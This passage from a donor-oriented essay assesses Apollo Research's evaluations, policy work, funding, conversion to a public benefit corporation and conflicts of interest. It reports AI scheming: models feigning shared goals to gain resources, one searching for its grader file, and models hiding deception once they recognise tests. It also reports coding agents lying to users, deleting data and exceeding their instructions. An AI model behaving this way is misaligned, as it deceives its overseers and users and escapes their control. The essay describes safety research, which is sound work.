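Taking part is also risky, because a weak assessment with Apollo's name on it could strengthen OpenAI's case against publicly led oversight. According to Faisal, OpenAI has argued that the US government lacks the expertise and that companies can host independent evaluators instead. Meinke's complaint suggests that Apollo would rather strain the relationship than put its name to a weak assessment, which is a point in favour of its independence.

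Mowshowitz, writing before the dispute became public, took a middle view. He was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners for valuable investigations, but insisted that the arrangement fell short of the access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September. He put Apollo among "Four Good Picks". These comments are more recent than his donor guide, but they concern Apollo's competence as an evaluator, not its need for donations.

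### Work with governments

In October 2023, during its first year, Apollo published recommendations for the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute and later the AI Security Institute. They covered the taskforce's possible future as a regulator and the importance of national security. Apollo's partnership with the institute followed. The contract to supply expertise shows that officials valued Apollo's technical help, but it isn't evidence that Apollo changed policy.

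Since then, Apollo's governance team has concentrated on internal deployment and on loss of control, meaning situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *Behind Closed Doors*, its primer on internal deployment, covers the legal and management problems that arise when companies use powerful models before outsiders have seen them. A member of the team led the chapter on loss of control in the International AI Safety Report 2026, according to Apollo's update of May 2026. This role carries more influence than a citation because chapter authors choose which risks and remedies officials read about. In the same update, Apollo said it would open an office in Washington in June because the US government had become much more interested in its work.

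It is hard to find a government decision that Apollo clearly caused. In December 2025, Apollo Research (2025) pointed out that Section 1533 of the annual US defence law closely reflected one of its policy priorities, and mentioned a memo it had published on testing AI systems for national security. But Apollo also noted that the section reflected the administration's AI Action Plan, which is a simpler explanation for the resemblance.

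European law may give Apollo a better chance to influence developers. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers of the riskiest models to carry out "state of the art" evaluations, including for loss of control. Apollo and AVERI have proposed that regulators issue guidance defining this standard to include white-box access, but regulators have not yet done so. If they did, developers would have to provide access that they now negotiate case by case.

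### Hobbhahn's case for urgency

Hobbhahn gave his fullest explanation of why he expects scheming in a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He argues that companies will train AI systems on tasks that take days or weeks because much of the money is there. During such training, a system told to cure cancer would learn that money, computing power and access to laboratories help with almost everything, and training would reinforce its pursuit of them. Because these resources are scarce, a system that strongly wanted them would come into conflict with people who also wanted them. If it was clever enough, it would see that pretending to share those people's goals sometimes works better than open conflict or a trade.

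He thinks language models are more likely to take this path than earlier systems that learned by trial and error. A program trained on Atari games could not infer how its trainers were scoring it, however much computing power it had. Language models have learned a great deal about how training works, and in some of the reasoning Apollo examined, a model searched for the file that contained its grader.

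Hobbhahn concludes that a large research programme on scheming should start immediately, because current models scheme just enough for researchers to study it and later ones may hide it too well. In his summary of the interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, puts the time left to study it at one to three years. He also compares training against scheming to running compliance workshops for hedge fund traders while promoting them for their profits, so that the traders learn to recognise the tests and hide their violations.

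A sceptic of Hobbhahn's prediction could cite Apollo's own results. Companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning after 2024, yet Apollo found that o3 and o4-mini scored lower than o1 on its scheming tests, and it reported low rates of covert deception for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Hobbhahn can answer that models have become better at recognising tests, but this makes his prediction hard to refute, because low rates would then count as concealment rather than as evidence against it. The research on reward-seeking avoids this problem by measuring how training changes a model's preferences, and embedded evaluators could avoid it by checking records of real use.

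In his January 2025 essay *What's the short timeline plan?*, Hobbhahn assumes that AI able to do the work of top researchers could plausibly arrive by 2027. He complains that no company had published a convincing plan for this, and argues that a good plan should not count on scientific breakthroughs. He says developers should, at a minimum, keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from being stolen and make sure that the first AI to greatly speed up alignment research is not scheming. His first priorities include keeping models' written reasoning readable and faithful, and monitoring it. A weakness in this plan became clear in an interview a few months later, when he read out a passage of o3's hidden reasoning full of phrases like "disclaim vantage" and admitted that he did not know what it meant.

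*Catastrophe through Chaos*, which Hobbhahn published later the same month, disputes that a disaster must have one clear cause, such as a scheming AI or a would-be dictator. He expects rivalry between companies, tension between states, domestic politics and possibly misaligned AI to reach a crisis at the same time, leaving decision-makers too overwhelmed to handle any of them well. The argument is plausible but of limited use to a donor choosing between charities, because almost any work that makes institutions more competent would help. It also suggests that Apollo's speciality is only one part of the solution.

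Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the strongest general case against this urgency in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that even very capable AI will take decades to transform society because organisations adopt new technology slowly, which gives institutions time to adapt. Their argument is weakest for AI companies' use of new models in their own research, which Apollo now focuses on. A company can use a new model this way the day training ends, without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt it.

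Hobbhahn relied on that kind of evidence when he testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Hobbhahn (2026) recounts that Claude could speed up the code for training a small model by a factor of 3 in May 2025 and 52 in April 2026. Claude also led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. He argued that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse as capabilities grew, and urged the government to act before models learned to hide their deception. His figures support the claim that capabilities grew, but the claim that detection got worse depends on Apollo's findings about evaluation awareness.

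Senators were split over whether slowing AI down would hand China the lead, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). That worry is a serious objection to a general slowdown but a weaker one to outside inspection, because a company can keep building while it is inspected. The chairman, Josh Hawley, wanted developers to pay for damage their AI agents cause, and used the hearing to promote a bill he was preparing. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes his call for regulation as at odds with much of his own party and the White House. Hawley gave Hobbhahn a sympathetic hearing but still had to persuade his colleagues.

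## Who pays for Apollo, and what a donation can still fund

Philanthropists paid for most of Apollo's early work. When the founders launched it in May 2023, they expected to be $1.4 million short in the first year and thought they could use at most $7–10 million more. The following month, Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a start-up grant of $1,535,480, according to its *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023). It later added $2,178,700 for general support, a grant that Longterm Wiki's *Apollo Research — General Support* dates to May 2024.

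Jaan Tallinn was the second large backer. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists three awards from him totaling $882,500 ($490,000, $277,169 and $115,331), and he also gave the $251,000 from the 2024 round. Apollo received another $339,409 in eight gifts on Manifund, a website where donors support individual projects. Two of those gifts totaled $300,000, and the most recent of the eight, for $10,000, arrived almost two years ago.

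These sums come to about $5.2 million. Open Philanthropy provided over 70% of it, and the six smaller gifts on Manifund made up less than 1%. The real total is higher, because Apollo had other donors and earned money from contracts.

In December 2024 Apollo's leaders were still looking for recurring seven-figure commitments. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) reports income from many foundations and donors, and from governments and AI companies, but not how much came from each. Apollo had kept an average of nine months' spending in reserve, above its own minimum of six, and its spending in each of the first three quarters of 2024 was within 3% of its budget, which it did not publish. The leaders wanted to hire more people, pay "less uncompetitive salaries" and spend less of their own time raising money. With its reserves, Apollo was in no immediate danger, but a few large, dependable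 donors would have helped it more than many small ones.

The same update announced that a new body, Apollo Research AI Foundation, had gained US nonprofit status, and that Apollo would leave its fiscal sponsor, Rethink Priorities, early in 2025. The departure seems to have been delayed, since a 2025 version of Apollo's donation page still directed gifts to Rethink Priorities. Apollo has not publicly explained what became of the foundation. It is also unclear whether Tallinn has given more since. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to announce its main recommendations for 2026 in September, according to *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2026), but it is unknown whether Apollo received one.

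### From a charity's project to a company

On 20 January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor and becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC). The new company needed the intellectual property Apollo had built up as a nonprofit, and charities generally may not transfer valuable assets to private owners for less than they are worth. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the property and bought it at that value, paying "the non-profit entity". It did not name the firm, publish the price or list what it bought. The price matters to past donors because it determines how much of the value they paid for remained in charitable hands.

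The company also raised money to build products by selling shares in a seed round, a start-up's first substantial fundraising from investors. The venture capital firm 50Y led the round, and nine other investors joined, including Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Investors offered more than Apollo accepted. Apollo did not disclose how much it raised or what share of the company it sold, so outsiders cannot tell how long the money will last or how much power the investors have.

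Delaware law, which governs many PBCs, gives directors wide discretion to balance the mission against shareholders' interests. As a safeguard, Apollo reserved the third seat on its board, and the sixth once the board has six members, for "mission directors", who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of rapid AI progress. Apollo Research's website still listed him as a director in July 2026.

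Mission directors would hold one of three board seats now and two of six later, so the other directors could outvote them unless they have a veto. Apollo has not said whether they do, or who can appoint and dismiss them. A director like Kokotajlo can still object, resign and tell the public why, which would embarrass a company that depends on its reputation for honesty. Apollo said it was working on further protections.

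The old nonprofit's future was unsettled in January. Apollo aimed to spend the nonprofit's remaining funds in line with its mission, for example on the field of evaluations, the science of scheming, or governance work on loss of control. The company works on all three, so the nonprofit could end up paying the company for research. That might be a sensible use of the money, but someone independent of the company would need to approve it. Apollo did not disclose how much money remained or who would decide.

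### The case for selling safety products

Apollo expected demand for its research and evaluations to outgrow what a nonprofit could supply. It also thought safety research was so far behind that catching up would take a much larger organisation. According to *Don't default to nonprofit*, the main financial difference from a for-profit is that a nonprofit can charge customers but cannot legally raise money by selling shares.

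Hobbhahn makes a more ambitious argument in *The case for AGI safety products*. He thinks some products can make a profit and also improve the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do), provided that what a company learns from its customers carries over to more dangerous systems. He expects the first AI that can automate AI research to be a scaled-up version of today's models, so monitoring tools for current agents should remain useful. He also thinks ordinary and extreme risks sometimes call for the same methods. For example, a company that learns to build accurate monitors for leaks of confidential data could adapt them to look for scheming.

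Apollo's first product, Watcher, checks a coding agent's actions before they run and blocks risky ones, according to Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring*.

Customers could also give Apollo evidence that it cannot get in a laboratory. Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) reports that coding agents in real use lie strategically to their users, delete data and go far beyond their instructions. The claim comes from a product launch, so Apollo had a reason to stress the danger. But if customers let Apollo study records of real work, those records would be especially valuable, because the models it tests increasingly recognise tests.

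The other part of Hobbhahn's case is the amount of money needed. He predicted that an organisation could usefully spend $10–100 million on computing power for automated safety research in 2026 or 2027. The low end of that range is almost twice the total of the grants listed above. He thinks foundations should pay for some of this, but that venture capital usually moves faster. He also expects a large market, since companies already spend the equivalent of 5–10% of the IT market on IT security.

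In the longer version of *The case for AGI safety products*, Hobbhahn calls such products "an actively bad idea" if commercial incentives differ too much from safety goals, because a company would then be "pulled sideways" towards short-term profit. He thinks monitoring is the most promising case but admits that nobody has yet verified this in practice. He also says his argument should not convince people who think AGI safety depends mainly on theoretical breakthroughs.

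One commenter on the post, who was also thinking of building monitors, worried that monitors would mainly make AI more reliable for businesses and so increase AI developers' profits. Hobbhahn agreed that good monitors might make AI products more useful, but thought they were unlikely to advance the most capable models and that the benefits outweighed the risk. Another commenter argued that successful start-ups usually change direction until they find something that sells, and can return to safety later with more money and staff. That may be good advice for a founder, but a donor who cares about scheming has no guarantee that the company will return to working on it.

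*Consider starting a for-profit company instead* reports a more general warning its author heard from many people, that founders should probably forget about doing good directly through their company's work. The essay acknowledges that opinions differ. Apollo has kept its research separate from its product team, but that separation will be tested if the product needs money or staff that the research team also wants.

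### Taking money from the companies it tests

Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for, including AI developers, to pay a fair market price. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), published two months before the PBC announcement, argues that evaluators deserve proper pay, as in more established industries, at least until a better system exists.

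Credit rating agencies show why this is risky. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies to rate the banks' own mortgage securities and could take their business elsewhere. The agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. An AI developer that dislikes Apollo's findings can likewise hire someone else. Most of Apollo's pre-release assessments have been for OpenAI, and Apollo has not disclosed what share of its income comes from OpenAI. However, its public complaint about the pilot suggests that the relationship has not stopped it from speaking out.

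Apollo has published four rules on conflicts of interest. It does not accept work if the payment depends on the outcome. It takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in an organisation must stay out of its evaluation. Apollo also refuses work that would misrepresent its research.

These rules would stop OpenAI from buying shares in Apollo or paying a bonus for a favourable report. They do not limit how much Apollo may earn from one client, so Apollo could still soften a report to win the next contract. The ban on outside money applies only to AI developers themselves, not to investors or donors who own shares in one. Apollo described these as only some details of its policy, so the full version may cover more.

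The product creates another conflict of interest. Watcher works with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, according to Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live*, and Apollo also tests both companies' models. An alarming evaluation could help Apollo sell monitors, while a dispute with either company could make it harder to keep Watcher working with that company's agent. Apollo's published rules cover individual staff members' financial interests but not Apollo's own interest in the product.

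### Two donors in December 2026

In 2025, an American taxpayer who wanted to support Apollo's research on scheming, whether with $10,000 or $1 million, could give to Rethink Priorities, email to earmark the gift for Apollo and claim a tax deduction. Rethink Priorities promised to assign the whole sum to Apollo. Donors in Britain, Canada and Germany had similar arrangements, although the German one applied only to gifts above €20,000. The options are less clear now that Apollo has become a company.

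| Possible recipient | US tax deduction? | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The PBC | No | Whether it accepts small gifts and can restrict them to research |
| Rethink Priorities | Yes | Whether it can still pass earmarked gifts to Apollo |
| Apollo's remaining nonprofit | Only if it is an eligible charity | Whether it accepts gifts, and what it will fund |
| Another charity that makes a grant to the PBC | Yes, if the charity controls the grant | Whether a suitable charity would agree |

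The donor with $10,000 should write to Apollo and Rethink Priorities before donating. If only the company can take the money, a donor who itemises deductions at a 24% marginal tax rate would lose up to $2,400 in tax savings. The gift would be less than 0.5% of Open Philanthropy's second grant, and probably a much smaller fraction of the seed round. It might pay for some computing time, but it is unlikely to change whom Apollo hires or what it studies.

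The donor with $1 million has more options, because a gift that large justifies the legal work of arranging a grant through another charity. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund has already supported companies. It opened its grants to them in 2023 and expected most or all of that money to come from Tallinn through a separate body, Survival and Flourishing .Com, according to its *SFF-2023-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2023). Apollo's $115,331 award that year came through that body. The fund's 2025 recommendations included $186,000 for Ulyssean PBC and $53,000 for Seldon Labs, another PBC. The donor could also buy shares if Apollo held another funding round, but that would be an investment and would add to the pressure for profit.

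A gift of $1 million is nearly half the size of Open Philanthropy's second grant and four times Tallinn's 2024 grant. It falls within the "medium" funding need that Mowshowitz gave Apollo, though he made that estimate before Apollo announced the seed round. Apollo says philanthropy will continue to cover part of its governance work and some of its research. Donations probably add the most there, because investors have little reason to pay for policy advice or for a study that might embarrass a client. A gift towards monitoring would mostly replace money investors are willing to provide.

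Even a restricted gift can end up funding Apollo's product, Watcher. If Apollo had already planned to spend $1 million of its own on governance, it could use a donor's $1 million instead and move its own money to Watcher. The donor should therefore ask what Apollo would spend on governance or scheming research without the gift, and how much Coefficient Giving and others have already promised. A one-time gift would also leave Apollo looking for the same sum a year later, which was the problem its leaders described in 2024.
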